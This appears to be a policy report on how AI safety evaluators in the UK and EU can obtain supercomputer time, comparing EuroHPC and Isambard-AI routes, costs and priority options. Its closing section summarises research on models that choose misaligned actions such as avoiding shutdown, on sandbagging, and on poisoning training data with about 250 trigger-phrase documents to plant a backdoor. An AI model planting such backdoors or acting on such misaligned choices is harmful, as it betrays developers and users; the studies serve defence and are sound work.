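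Demand was low at first. By November 2024 the earlier call had made 25 awards totalling 1 million node hours, out of 90 million across EuroHPC's three main calls, according to EuroHPC JU. That total was about as much as EuroHPC offered at a single cut-off. By spring 2026 Leonardo and MeluXina were unavailable to new AI for Science projects because of high demand, according to a copy of the notice in Granted AI's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects*. The official notice in November no longer named machines, but still advised applicants to choose another system if the one they wanted was full.

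Changing machines can make an evaluator's work harder. Of the machines in the call (LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and MeluXina), only MareNostrum 5 has GPUs built to run 8-bit models. JUPITER, which has the most suitable GPUs and by far the largest number of them, is not in this call, but researchers can apply for it through the Regular and Extreme Scale calls.

EuroHPC is building a shared platform that will give users one log-in and common software across its machines. EuroHPC JU plans the second release for the end of 2026, according to *The EuroHPC Supercomputing Infrastructure*. The platform should make moving between them easier, but older GPUs will still be limited by their memory and the number formats they support.

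Like the AIRR awards, EuroHPC time comes without money for salaries, but EuroHPC does provide some expert help. Its EPICURE project advises users free of charge on making their code run efficiently, and national competence centres help applicants estimate how many GPUs they need. This help is particularly useful for a small safety team that has never used a supercomputer.

In return, users have to acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications, contribute to its events and submit a final report. EuroHPC also says the free time is for open science, which means publishing the results. A team that studies whether a model can help build weapons should therefore agree beforehand on what it may leave out of its publications.

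### What the call means by "ethical Artificial Intelligence"

EuroHPC's notice for the science call lists "ethical Artificial Intelligence" first among its areas of focus, ahead of machine learning and generative AI. Little else in the call suggests that EuroHPC gives priority to research on the ethics or safety of AI.

The phrase appears in a list of technologies and is not defined. According to the next sentence, the call is for research activities that "rely on AI models as part of their research workflow", such as using a model to predict the shape of a protein. None of the three criteria mentions ethics or safety, so in the part of the call open to everyone, a project on the risks of AI has no advantage over one on protein folding.

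The wording is also older than the science track. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI and Data-Intensive Applications* (2025), which was aimed at companies and public bodies, used nearly the same phrase. NCC Montenegro's *EuroHPC JU Call for Proposals*, a summary of the current call written for researchers in that country, left out the word "ethical" and described AI as an enabler of scientific discovery. The phrase most likely reflects the 2024 regulation on AI factories, which treats ethical AI as a condition users must meet.

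Safety research can still fit the call. A researcher who tests a model for dangerous abilities or studies its activations relies on an AI model, even though the model is the object of the research rather than a tool. NCC Montenegro lists both training and testing as uses of the machines. A safety group would do well to present its project as a scientific study with a clear method. The word "ethical" may help it explain why the subject belongs in the call, but will not earn it extra points.

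### The general calls

Benchmark and Development access are quicker for universities. EuroHPC assesses only the project's technical feasibility, and the cut-off is the first of every month. Decisions follow two weeks later, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), although IT4Innovations allows three weeks in its list of 2026 deadlines.

The name "Benchmark" is misleading for AI researchers, who use the word for a test of a model's abilities. EuroHPC uses it for a test of how well software runs on a particular machine. Some Benchmark projects produce more than such tests. EuroHPC JU gave its 2025 Best Paper award to Özgür Uğur of the Turkish company NewMind AI, whose team had used 400 node hours of Benchmark access on Karolina to develop AI tools for lawyers (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

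Development access is for writing and improving code and algorithms. It suits a team building a new evaluation tool or adapting its software to a EuroHPC machine. It lasts up to a year, longer than a Playground, Fast Lane or science award, so the team can get access before knowing which models developers will release.

The Regular and Extreme Scale calls are too slow for testing new models. In 2026, Regular applications closed on 30 March and 4 September. According to EuroHPC JU's *Documents*, the board approved the March projects on 27 July, almost four months after the cut-off. It approved the Extreme Scale projects, which had presumably applied by 4 May, on 17 November, six and a half months later.

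These calls are better for experiments that researchers can plan a year ahead, such as training a series of models from scratch. In the earlier example, one training run with a 7-billion-parameter model took about 14,600 GPU hours, so the smallest Regular award would be enough for five such runs. The Extreme Scale call is open to every field of science, to industry and to the public sector, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call open*, but applicants must show that they need an extremely large amount of computing.

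### Applying through a host country

Researchers in a country that owns part of a machine can also apply for time from their country's share. For example, IT4Innovations, the Czech centre that runs Karolina, reported in 2025 that EuroHPC projects get 35% of the machine's capacity. The centre also holds its own calls for public grants. LUMI belongs to a group of countries that includes Finland, Norway and Poland, and each country has its own share.

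National routes are not necessarily faster. In Norway, Sigma2 (2026) allocates computing time in six-month periods that start on 1 April and 1 October, so a researcher who has missed a round may wait longer than for a EuroHPC science award. The main benefit of a national route is a second chance, with different reviewers and perhaps less competition, but it is open only to researchers who work in a country with a share.

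### How much faster companies get access

EuroHPC intended to favour companies. Its March 2026 slides describe the AI factory access modes as a way to "prioritise AI innovators", meaning start-ups, growing companies and other small businesses. It had already announced that it was making applications faster and simpler to suit industry (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

The difference in waiting time between companies and universities is greatest for small awards. A start-up can get 5,000 GPU hours in two working days. A university that wants a similar amount has to use Benchmark or Development access and waits two to seven weeks, depending on when the next cut-off falls. For 100,000 GPU hours, a company waits about a month at most and a university waits one to three months.

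A university group cannot apply to Playground by itself. EuroHPC's description of the call mentions "entry level users" as well as small companies, which could be read as including universities, but the same page says the call is for industry, and EuroHPC's FAQ excludes applicants from other sectors. A university spin-out can use Playground, as perhaps can a company that leads a joint project with academics.

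Development access narrows the gap more. A group that already has an award can start testing a new model as soon as it has downloaded the weights, possibly sooner than a start-up that has yet to apply to Playground could. But the group has to plan ahead, and its award may be too small for long agent tests.

Universities can get more computing time. The smallest science award is larger than the biggest Fast Lane award, and the Regular and Extreme Scale calls mostly serve scientific computing. Start-ups also may not be the users who benefit most from these machines. Interface's *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025), an independent policy brief on the first 13 AI factories, concluded that they suit research on training medium-sized models but are not enough to boost commercial AI across the EU.

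Public authorities get no fast track either. They can use the science call and the general calls on the same terms as universities, so a national regulator that wanted to test a model quickly would face the same cut-off dates.

### What researchers in the UK may use

Researchers in the UK can apply for Union access time as well as time on the AIRR. The UK joined EuroHPC in May 2024, and the UK government's *UK joins European super-computing scheme* (2024) lists eight machines that British researchers can use, including LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5.

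Who can apply depends on when EuroHPC acquired the machine. Applicants for the older machines can come from any country that took part in Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme until 2020, and EuroHPC names the UK among them. For machines acquired after 2020, such as JUPITER, the applicant's country has to be associated with either the Digital Europe Programme or Horizon Europe, which succeeded Horizon 2020. The UK has joined only Horizon Europe, which is enough under this wording. The UK government also said that joining had secured access to future EuroHPC machines.

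The AI calls have similar rules, so a British start-up should be able to apply through Playground and a British university through the science call. However, the UK cannot receive EuroHPC grants that Digital Europe funds, and the government warned that some EuroHPC projects might be open only to EU member states. British applicants should check the conditions of each call, particularly for the new AI factory machines. They also have no access to a host country's share of computing time, because the UK does not co-own any of the machines.

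EuroHPC matters most to British safety researchers when the UK has no large call open, as in August 2026. A university group that needed 100,000 GPU hours that month could have applied to EuroHPC by 1 September and started work by 1 October.

### Testing a new open-weight model within a month

Suppose a university group in an eligible country had no computing time and wanted to begin testing Mistral Large 4 within a month of its release on 29 October 2026. It would have had the options below, which are listed with the industrial routes and the UK's Gateway for comparison.

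| Route | Next deadline | Expected access | Days after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground (companies only) | None | 2 November | 4 |
| Fast Lane (companies only) | None | 4 November | 6 |
| Benchmark or Development | 1 November | 15 to 22 November | 17 to 24 |
| Gateway (UK only) | None | About 29 November | 31 |
| AI for Science, October cut-off | 30 October | By 30 November | 32 |
| AI for Science, December cut-off | 11 December | By 11 January | 74 |

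The group could have met its target through Benchmark or Development access, but only by writing the application in three days. The science cut-off was at 10 a.m. the day after the release, so the group could realistically have met it only by writing most of the application beforehand.

The group was also lucky with the dates. If Mistral had published the weights on 2 November, the group would have had to wait for the December cut-off and could not have started until the middle of that month. If a decision takes two weeks, a group can get access within 30 days only if a cut-off falls in the first 16 days after the release, which happens about half the time. If the decision takes three weeks, the cut-off has to fall in the first nine days, and the chance drops to about 30%.

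MareNostrum 5 would be the best choice among the machines in the science call if it had time available. Each of its GPUs has 64 gigabytes of memory, so storing the model's weights would take at least 17 of them. In practice the group would use five nodes (20 GPUs), and running one copy of the model would take 120 node hours a day.

The group might plan 2,000 agent runs of 30 minutes each. If the model handled 20 runs at once, as in the earlier example, the test would take 50 hours and use 250 node hours. That is slightly more than the smallest Benchmark award of 200 node hours, but well within the smallest Development award of 800. With two-hour runs, the test would use 1,000 node hours, and the group would need a larger award or fewer runs.

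A better plan would have been to apply for Development access before the release. If the group had applied by 1 September, it could have spent October adapting its tests to MareNostrum 5. On 29 October it would only have had to download the weights, copy them to the machine and join the queue. The group would have had to describe the work accurately, as developing evaluation software that it would try out on new models. EuroHPC might have objected if the group had used the award mainly for a large study of one model.

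For that study, the group could apply to the science call by 11 December and use its early results to support the application. Even the smallest award, 20,000 node hours, would be enough to run one copy of the model for 167 days, nearly the whole six months. But the study might not begin until 11 January, ten weeks after the model's public release.

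## Whether government evaluators have priority

The UK government has promised UK AISI priority on the AIRR and, separately, a share of the AIRR's capacity. It did not specify in these commitments the size of the share or how the priority works. The institute has used Isambard-AI since the first trials. In the EU, the AI Office can probably apply for EuroHPC time like any other public body. EuroHPC's Governing Board could also give it time without a call, but it is unclear whether the board has done so.

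A promise of access can mean eligibility, a reserved share or priority. An evaluator might want 80 GPUs for a week to put a new open-weight model through 2,000 eight-hour agent runs. If the evaluator is merely eligible, it can apply for the hours, but the reviewers may refuse. If it has a reserved share, the hours are already set aside for it. If it has priority, it gets the 80 GPUs ahead of people who were already waiting. An evaluator with a large reserved share but no priority may still have to queue.

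| Evaluator | Can apply | Reserved share | Priority over other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Yes | Promised in 2025, size not stated | Promised in 2023, rule not stated |
| EU AI Office | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| University safety groups | Yes | None in the open calls | None in the open calls |

In the UK, eligibility is easier to establish than priority. Baroness Lloyd, a government minister, told the House of Lords in February 2026 that the AIRR was free for public sector organisations, scientists and smaller companies. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, includes her answer on its page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

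### What the UK government promised

The promise of priority dates from the Bletchley Park summit. On 1 November 2023 the UK government offered the Frontier AI Taskforce priority access to the AIRR, but wrote only that the AIRR would "support" the planned AI Safety Institute. The next day the Taskforce became the institute, and DSIT's policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised it "priority access to state-of-the-art compute provided by the AI Research Resource". A government press release from the same day, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, repeated the commitment.

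DSIT did not define priority or attach any GPU hours to it. But it said the institute would receive its 2024–25 budget again every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money.

At first, there was little public computing capacity on which the institute could have priority. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that neither British site had been fully operational in July 2024. Isambard-AI was still under construction, and Dawn offered limited early access to around 400 Intel chips, according to another answer, also headed *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The small first phase of Isambard-AI had already launched, however, and Computer Weekly reported that Jonathan Berry, then AI minister, named the institute at the launch as one of the organisations that would benefit from it.

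The slides that Williams and Alam presented in April 2024 are the best evidence of how the AI Safety Institute would get computing time on Isambard-AI. A diagram of the machine's services shows the institute beside the government's and UKRI's allocation schemes and the shares belonging to the University of Bristol and the National Composites Centre, where the machine stands. This suggests that the institute had its own share, but the diagram does not show its size. The slides also summarise the terms of the machine's grant, under which UKRI manages access and has "discretion as to use and prioritisation". UKRI could therefore decide how much priority the institute received in practice.

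According to the same slides, an early DSIT proposal listed "AI safety and understanding" among the high-impact research the AIRR should support. Such support would have helped university groups as well as the institute, but none of the later calls made safety a priority area.

In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects. They included £500 million for expanding the AIRR and £800 million for an exascale supercomputer in Edinburgh, which would have performed at least a billion billion calculations a second. Isambard-AI and Dawn were already funded and went ahead. The cuts therefore reduced the computing UK AISI could expect in future, but did not withdraw the promise.

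In July 2025, the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* created "dedicated tracks" for UK AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, and made each responsible for allocating its own capacity. UK AISI should therefore be able to start a project without entering a competition or getting UKRI's approval. This gives it a reserved share of capacity, but the government did not say that the institute's jobs would run before anyone else's.

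One of the roadmap's general principles comes closer to giving government evaluators priority. The government wrote that it would use the AIRR to respond quickly to urgent needs, including "public health threats and security scenarios". The release of a dangerous open-weight model could count as a security scenario, but someone in government would have to decide that it did.

UK AISI itself still claimed priority in November 2026, when its website listed "priority access" to over £1.5 billion of computing in the AIRR and the exascale programme. That sum must be the cost of the machines, not of the institute's share, because it is about five times the lifetime cost of Isambard-AI. It also covers computing that nobody can use yet, because the government revived the Edinburgh project in 2025 and expects the new machine in 2027. The sum does not obviously match current budgets, so it may be left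 over from earlier plans.

### What UK AISI has received

UK AISI gets time on Isambard-AI. The institute has relied on the machine since the early pilots, for work ranging from daily coding to large-scale model training, according to the University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026). The university has an interest in showing that its machine is useful, but Jason Gwartz of UK AISI gives a similar account. His abstract for the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026* (2026) calls the machine a "critical part" of the institute's safety research and mentions large training and fine-tuning jobs. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* also reports that UK AISI used Isambard-AI for a study with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science.

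None of these accounts gives the number of GPU hours, the institute's share of the machine or how long its jobs wait. The government has been more open about the other dedicated track. Companies backed by Sovereign AI can each receive up to a million GPU hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That is about 2% of what Isambard-AI could provide in a year. UK AISI might receive less than one of these companies or many times more. The government may want to keep details of sensitive tests secret, but an annual total would reveal little about them.

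The public rules for Isambard-AI's queue do not settle whether UK AISI has priority, because a computing centre can favour one group without mentioning it in the guide for ordinary users. Slurm, the program that manages the queue, offers several ways to do this. TU Delft's *Priorities and waiting times*, a guide to a Dutch university's cluster, explains the order in which Slurm considers jobs:

1. Jobs that can interrupt other people's jobs and take their processors
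2. Jobs that have booked processors in advance
3. Jobs in a high-ranking section of the machine
4. Jobs with a high individual score
5. Jobs that joined the queue earlier

Delft has switched off the first option and gives the highest-ranking sections to research groups that contributed hardware. BriCS could give UK AISI any of these advantages. A high individual score only moves a job up the queue, whereas the right to interrupt other jobs could provide GPUs within minutes.

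Until recently, the difference may not have mattered much. In a mid-2026 episode of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's podcast, *Node to Node*, Emma Hindley, the official in charge of the AIRR, said that Isambard-AI was not completely full when researchers analysed its value. In the same episode, the centre's director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, described the machine as "full all the time". Every call for access was oversubscribed by July, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. The government can give UK AISI priority on a machine with spare GPUs with almost no effect on other projects, but when the machine is full, every GPU the institute uses delays another project. The institute's use of the pilot machine is therefore weak evidence that it would get 80 GPUs quickly today.

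UK AISI probably uses commercial cloud as well. The AI Security Institute has advertised for an engineer to help secure "our cloud" and its software development systems. Another advert, reproduced in Tech Nation's *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer*, asks for deep knowledge of security on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. These adverts suggest that part of the institute's work runs on AWS, but they do not show how much it spends there or whether it rents GPUs. It could be using AWS to test closed models, which mostly requires ordinary processors. The institute promises recruits "ample compute" without naming the source.

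### What computing the AI Office may use

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to use its powers under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models and to require developers to give it access to them. The AI Office needs few GPUs to test a model through a developer's API, but it needs its own hardware, or access to another organisation's, to fine-tune an open-weight model or study its activations.

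Some of that hardware could come from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The centre has its own computing facilities and hosts some open-weight language models for Commission staff. But running a model to help staff draft documents takes far less computing than running thousands of long agent tests.

The AI Office also pays outsiders to help with evaluations. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total. The contracts covered weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, manipulation, wider social risks and software for testing agents. UK AISI receives £66 million a year, so it gets the same amount in less than two months. A contractor may own GPUs, rent them or use a public machine, so the AI Office could rely on a commercial cloud company through a contractor.

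The AI Act also set up a scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the office and can warn it about dangerous models. The panel is a committee, not a laboratory, though members who work at universities may have supercomputer time for their own research. They could not assume that an award for open research would cover confidential work for a regulator.

EuroHPC has by far the most public computing in the EU. Its FAQ says public sector organisations, which should include the AI Office, can use the machines for free. However, users have to publish their results, and a regulator investigating a company would often have to keep its results secret, at least until it had finished. The ordinary calls for access therefore suit the office's research on testing methods better than its investigations.

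The FAQ also contains the sentence "Currently no privileged access is foreseen." It directly follows an answer about the national competence centres and may apply only to them. The page still lists calls and deadlines from 2024, so the sentence is poor evidence of the AI Office's current position.

The more promising route is the small percentage of Union access time that the Governing Board can give to strategic projects and emergencies without a competition. Destination Earth, an EU programme that simulates the planet's weather and climate, has received strategic access to LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5. The Commission runs that programme and has a seat on the board, so it knows how to request such access. These allocations need not appear in any call, so the AI Office could have one even though the published calls do not mention it.

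Even a very small strategic allocation would be useful. One per cent of the EU's half of JUPITER would be:

24,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 120 GPUs

These would provide about a million GPU hours a year, enough to run seven copies of Mistral Large 4 continuously, and could complete 2,000 eight-hour agent runs in under a week. The board would have to accept that testing AI models is a strategic use, and the office would need staff to run the tests.

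### The case for setting time aside

In 2023 DSIT argued that governments should evaluate AI models because most testing took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. It added that only governments could run some national security tests because these require secret knowledge. An evaluator that designs such a test has good reason to run it on a computer that neither the developer nor its business partners control.

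Evaluators also need access sooner than other users. A team that models proteins can usually wait a month for its GPUs, but an evaluator's warning about a new open-weight model is most useful in the first days after the model's release. Ordinary calls for applications do not consider this urgency, because they compare projects on quality and fit with national priorities.

The cost of serving evaluators first would be low. If they tested one new open-weight model a month, with 2,000 agent runs of 24 hours each, they would use:

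12 × 38,400 = 460,800 GPU hours a year

That is just under 1% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity, and less than half of what one Sovereign AI company can receive. Studies of activations and experiments with training would take more compute, but researchers can plan those in advance and have less need for priority.

### Objections

Evaluators could instead rent commercial cloud computing, which the UK government's roadmap described as a source of "burst capacity", especially for running trained models. An evaluator needs this kind of capacity when a developer releases a new model. At $2 per GPU hour, the 12,800 GPU hours for 2,000 eight-hour agent runs would cost $25,600, which UK AISI could easily afford.

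But prices vary a great deal. In a presentation, BriCS's Gilham (2024) priced an Amazon server with eight H100s at about $100 an hour, or $12.50 per GPU hour. The same test would then cost $160,000. Gilham put the cost of renting the equivalent of Isambard-AI's second phase for a year at $578 million, "if you could even get them". Dividing Isambard-AI's total cost of over £300 million by five or six years of constant use gives roughly $1.40 to $1.70 per GPU hour. For a well-funded institute, the cloud is a sensible way to handle an occasional rush, but a public machine is better value for steady work. The cloud's speed doesn't help a university group with no money for computing.

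Evaluators who rent computing power from the largest cloud companies may also depend on a firm with a stake in the models they test. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, whose models UK AISI evaluates. According to the UK government, the head of Amazon's cloud business described Amazon as one of the world's leading AI developers when welcoming the institute's launch.

The seriousness of this conflict depends on what the cloud company could do. Secretly reading a customer's test questions would break its contract and could ruin its business with other customers. The company could more easily see when the evaluator was busy and how many GPUs it used, raise its prices, or close the account. A paying customer has more protection than a researcher using donated computing, and evaluators can choose a company that does not build frontier models. The University of Bristol reports large investments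 in Britain by two such companies, Nebius and Nscale. They are not fully independent of the industry either, since Nebius has large contracts with Microsoft and Meta. A public machine removes most of this dependence on the industry, although it still runs on chips from Nvidia, which also invests in AI developers.

Another objection is that evaluators lack model access and skilled staff more than they lack GPUs. Sid Black of UK AISI, who has studied sandbagging (when a model deliberately does badly in a test), provides some support for this. He wrote in his abstract for the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's summit that the most effective methods for detecting sandbagging need "deep model access that external evaluators often lack". DSIT also acknowledged in 2023 that the institute's work would depend on access to frontier systems, and called talent a "key input".

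This objection is right about the newest closed models, because public computing cannot give evaluators deeper access to them. It is weaker for open-weight models, because evaluators already have the deepest access possible and can be limited by hardware. Computing also helps attract staff. UK AISI mentions its computing in job adverts because researchers who could work for an AI company want to know they will be able to run large experiments.

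Supercomputing centres have reason to worry that reserved GPUs will stand idle. The 2,000 runs of 24 hours would need 240 GPUs to finish within a week. If BriCS reserved these GPUs all year and evaluators used them for one week a month, the GPUs would be idle 77% of the time while other researchers queued. The UK government has complained that the old allocation system "prioritised system utilisation over outcomes", so it accepts some idle time in return for better results. But it would struggle to defend that much idle time on a machine where every call is oversubscribed.

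Centres can avoid most of the waste by lending out the reserved processors. At North Carolina State University, some research groups have bought their own part of a shared cluster. The university's *Slurm Partitions and Resources* explains that anyone can use these processors when they are idle, for jobs of less than two hours. If Isambard-AI adopted this rule, an evaluator would wait two hours at most. The university is also trying out longer jobs, which the system can interrupt if the owners need their processors back. Many AI training programs save their progress regularly and would lose little if interrupted.

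Other scientists and companies can reasonably ask why evaluators should go first. Hindley said the government built Isambard-AI to get faster scientific breakthroughs and the economic growth that follows from them. In the same conversation she said of the AIRR, "This is not about advancing specific areas, this is about advancing science." A week's delay to a project on Alzheimer's disease is a loss too, and nobody can show in advance that testing a particular model will prevent any harm.

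However, the government already treats some users differently. It favours a list of scientific fields in its largest calls and has given start-ups their own track. Safety testing would need a much smaller exception, around 1% of one machine. It could also benefit the other users, many of whom build their research on open-weight models and would want to know about hidden faults in them. The argument weakens as the share grows. At 10% of Isambard-AI, evaluators would use 4.8 million GPU hours a year, more than half of what the government offered in its open-access call of June 2026.

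### Four ways to provide the computing

| Option | What evaluators would get | Wait for 80 GPUs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of GPU hours | At 1% of Isambard-AI, 477,000 hours a year | As long as the ordinary queue | Little help in an urgent case |
| Urgent-access queue | The next GPUs that become free | Probably under an hour, at most a day | Someone has to decide what is urgent |
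| Separate secure cluster | Their own GPUs, network and administrators | None, if the cluster is large enough | Fixed size, and the hardware ages |
| Cloud budget | GPUs from a commercial company | Minutes if the company has them | Price, supply and the owner's interests |

A fixed share is the simplest form of priority to run. UK AISI's dedicated track appears to be of this kind, though the government may have added other rights. A fixed share suits research that continues all year, such as training models from scratch, because the team can plan around a known number of hours. The share could also be particular processors instead of hours. Evaluators would then not have to queue, but the processors would often stand idle unless the centre lent them out.

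An urgent-access queue needs fewer resources than one might expect, because of Isambard-AI's 24-hour limit on ordinary jobs. If the machine is full and its jobs finish at an even rate throughout the day, it frees at least:

5,448 ÷ 24 = 227 GPUs an hour

An evaluator at the front of the queue would therefore wait about 20 minutes for 80 GPUs, or just over an hour for 240. In the worst case, if every job had started at the same moment, the wait would be a day. BriCS would not have to interrupt anyone's work. The evaluator would have to restart its own jobs every day because of the same limit, but would go to the front of the queue each time.

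The difficulty with a queue for urgent work is deciding who may use it and when. Many researchers would declare their own work urgent if they could. A simple rule might open the queue for two weeks after the release of any open-weight model above a certain size or test score. It could admit only approved teams with tests ready to run, and cap the number of GPUs they use. In its larger calls, the government has already reserved the right to pause projects for "urgent national requirements", so it accepts that urgent work can take priority. Publishing a rule would let evaluators rely on that priority.

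A separate cluster makes most sense for work that should not share a machine with hundreds of other projects, such as testing models that researchers have deliberately stripped of their safeguards or, if a developer ever agreed, examining the weights of a closed model. The cluster could be small. Ten servers like Zenith's would have 80 GPUs and could run at least ten copies of Mistral Large 4. At $40,000 to $50,000 per GPU, the servers would cost $3.2 million to $4 million, plus the cost of a secure building, electricity and staff.

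Part of an existing machine might be used instead of a new site. HPE, which built Isambard-AI, said at the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's summit that it had extended the machine's network software to isolate groups of users in secure research environments. This would be cheaper, but a developer might still refuse to put its model weights there.

A cloud budget is the quickest option to set up, and the UK already has a precedent for it. The UK government added commercial cloud credits to the AIRR's calls in July 2026, although only companies could apply. At $2 per GPU hour, the same maximum award would pay for 20 of an academic team's eight-hour tests. The government could require the money to go to cloud companies that do not develop frontier models.

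These options work best together. UK AISI could use its fixed share for long research projects, an urgent queue for new open-weight models and commercial cloud for the ordinary processors that tests of closed models require. The separate cluster can wait until it is definitely needed, for example when a developer is willing to hand over a model. The AI Office could start with a small strategic allocation from EuroHPC, which the board already has the power to grant.

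BriCS is also developing an inference service that may reduce the need for reserved GPUs. In mid-2026 McIntosh-Smith said on *Node to Node* that the centre had a prototype, which would keep several models running on Isambard-AI and answer requests from many users. Evaluators could query an open-weight model without starting their own copy or waiting in the queue. They would still need their own GPUs to fine-tune the model or study its activations, and large agent tests could overload a shared service.

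University safety groups would gain nothing from these arrangements if only government bodies could use them, but UK AISI could give them access without a new scheme. Sovereign AI already passes its AIRR time on to the companies it supports, and UK AISI is also responsible for allocating its own capacity. UK AISI has more than £15 million for research grants, and Amazon has offered cloud credits to some of the researchers the institute funds. If UK AISI added GPU hours on Isambard-AI to its grants, academics could get both staff funding and time on a public machine through one application.

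## Safety research that has used the public machines

UK AISI has given outside researchers time on Isambard at least once. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) credit the institute with giving them access. Most of the team work at Geodesic Research, a safety research group in Cambridge. Their paper is one of five published safety studies discussed here that used an Isambard machine, and all five have at least one author at UK AISI.

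Across the five, the researchers studied how models learn to behave badly and what developers could do about it, mostly using models they had trained or altered themselves. None tested a newly released model for dangerous abilities.

### Training models from scratch

Many texts on the internet, from science fiction to safety research, describe AI systems that deceive or disobey people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models trained on such texts learn to act the same way. The team compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the team filtered out text about AI, which removed about 9% of the data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of their data. One model's documents described AIs that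 misbehave, and the other's described AIs that behave well under pressure.

The team then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that the AI pursued goals its developers did not intend, for example by avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training data | Scenarios covered by the invented documents | Other scenarios |
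|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The last column matters most. The team had generated thousands of documents for each scenario in the first group, so a model could have done well there by reproducing its training data. There were no such documents for the second group, but the documents about well-behaved AIs still reduced misaligned choices there from 40% to 6%. The documents about misbehaving AIs had no effect on that group.

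Much of the benefit remained after the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Training on the good examples lowered the models' scores in tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points on average.

Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and models this small can't do long tasks. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once because they lacked the resources to repeat the runs. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 45% to 9%, but it could more easily explain the rise from 45% to 51%.

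Each full training run took about 20,000 H100 hours. That is about a quarter more than the 15,800 hours estimated by assuming six calculations per parameter per token and 40% efficiency. The team reused an existing model for the ordinary version and trained at least three others from scratch, which took at least about 60,000 GPU hours in total. A Gateway award of 10,000 hours would have covered about half of one run. The authors thank the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing for access to Isambard and Cambridge Inference for supporting their computing. They do not explain how they obtained the time in Bristol or how much of the work ran there.

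Later studies of the same question could use far less computing time. The team found that adding the good examples in only the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After chatbot training, the model trained on them only at the end chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout. The last 1% is about a billion tokens, or roughly 30 GPU hours by the same rule. Since the team has published its models, another group could test many sets of documents with one Gateway award.

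For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained many more models to study sabotage. An attacker can publish web pages hoping that a developer will train a model on them and so give it a backdoor. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they are trained on more text.

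The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, but 100 were too few. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. An attacker may therefore need no more documents to poison a large model than a small one.

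The team repeated each version of the experiment three times, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. However, the backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than a danger, and the team did not test whether it would survive the safety training that commercial models receive. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor.

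It is unclear how much of this work depended on public computing. The study was a collaboration between UK AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Souly and colleagues acknowledge Isambard-AI but do not specify which experiments ran on it. They ran a set of smaller experiments on Baskerville, a public machine in Birmingham. Javier Rando, who had posts at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, carried out the 72 large training runs with advice from two Anthropic colleagues, possibly on the company's own processors. The result is useful to anyone who trains a model, but Anthropic's involvement makes the study a poor example of research done without developers.

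### Altering and attacking existing models

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer could protect an open-weight model from hostile fine-tuning by keeping dangerous knowledge out of it. The team, mainly from UK AISI and the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, filtered text about potentially dangerous biology out of the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

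The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. No defence the team tried withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. The tests used harmless questions as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, so they do not show how the models would perform with truly dangerous material.

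Only the attacks ran on Isambard. CoreWeave, a cloud company, donated the GPUs used to develop the filters, and the authors thank another company, Prime Intellect, for fixing hardware problems during the main training. The attacks may not have run on Isambard-AI itself. The authors refer only to "the Isambard compute cluster" and thank the Met Office, the national weather service, for helping to maintain it, and older Isambard machines also served the Met Office.

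The attacks were also the cheap part. One attack with 300 million tokens requires:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations

Each attack took about 9 GPU hours. A hundred would cost less than $2,000 at $2 per GPU hour, so the team could easily have rented the processors. The expensive training runs apparently did not use a public supercomputer.

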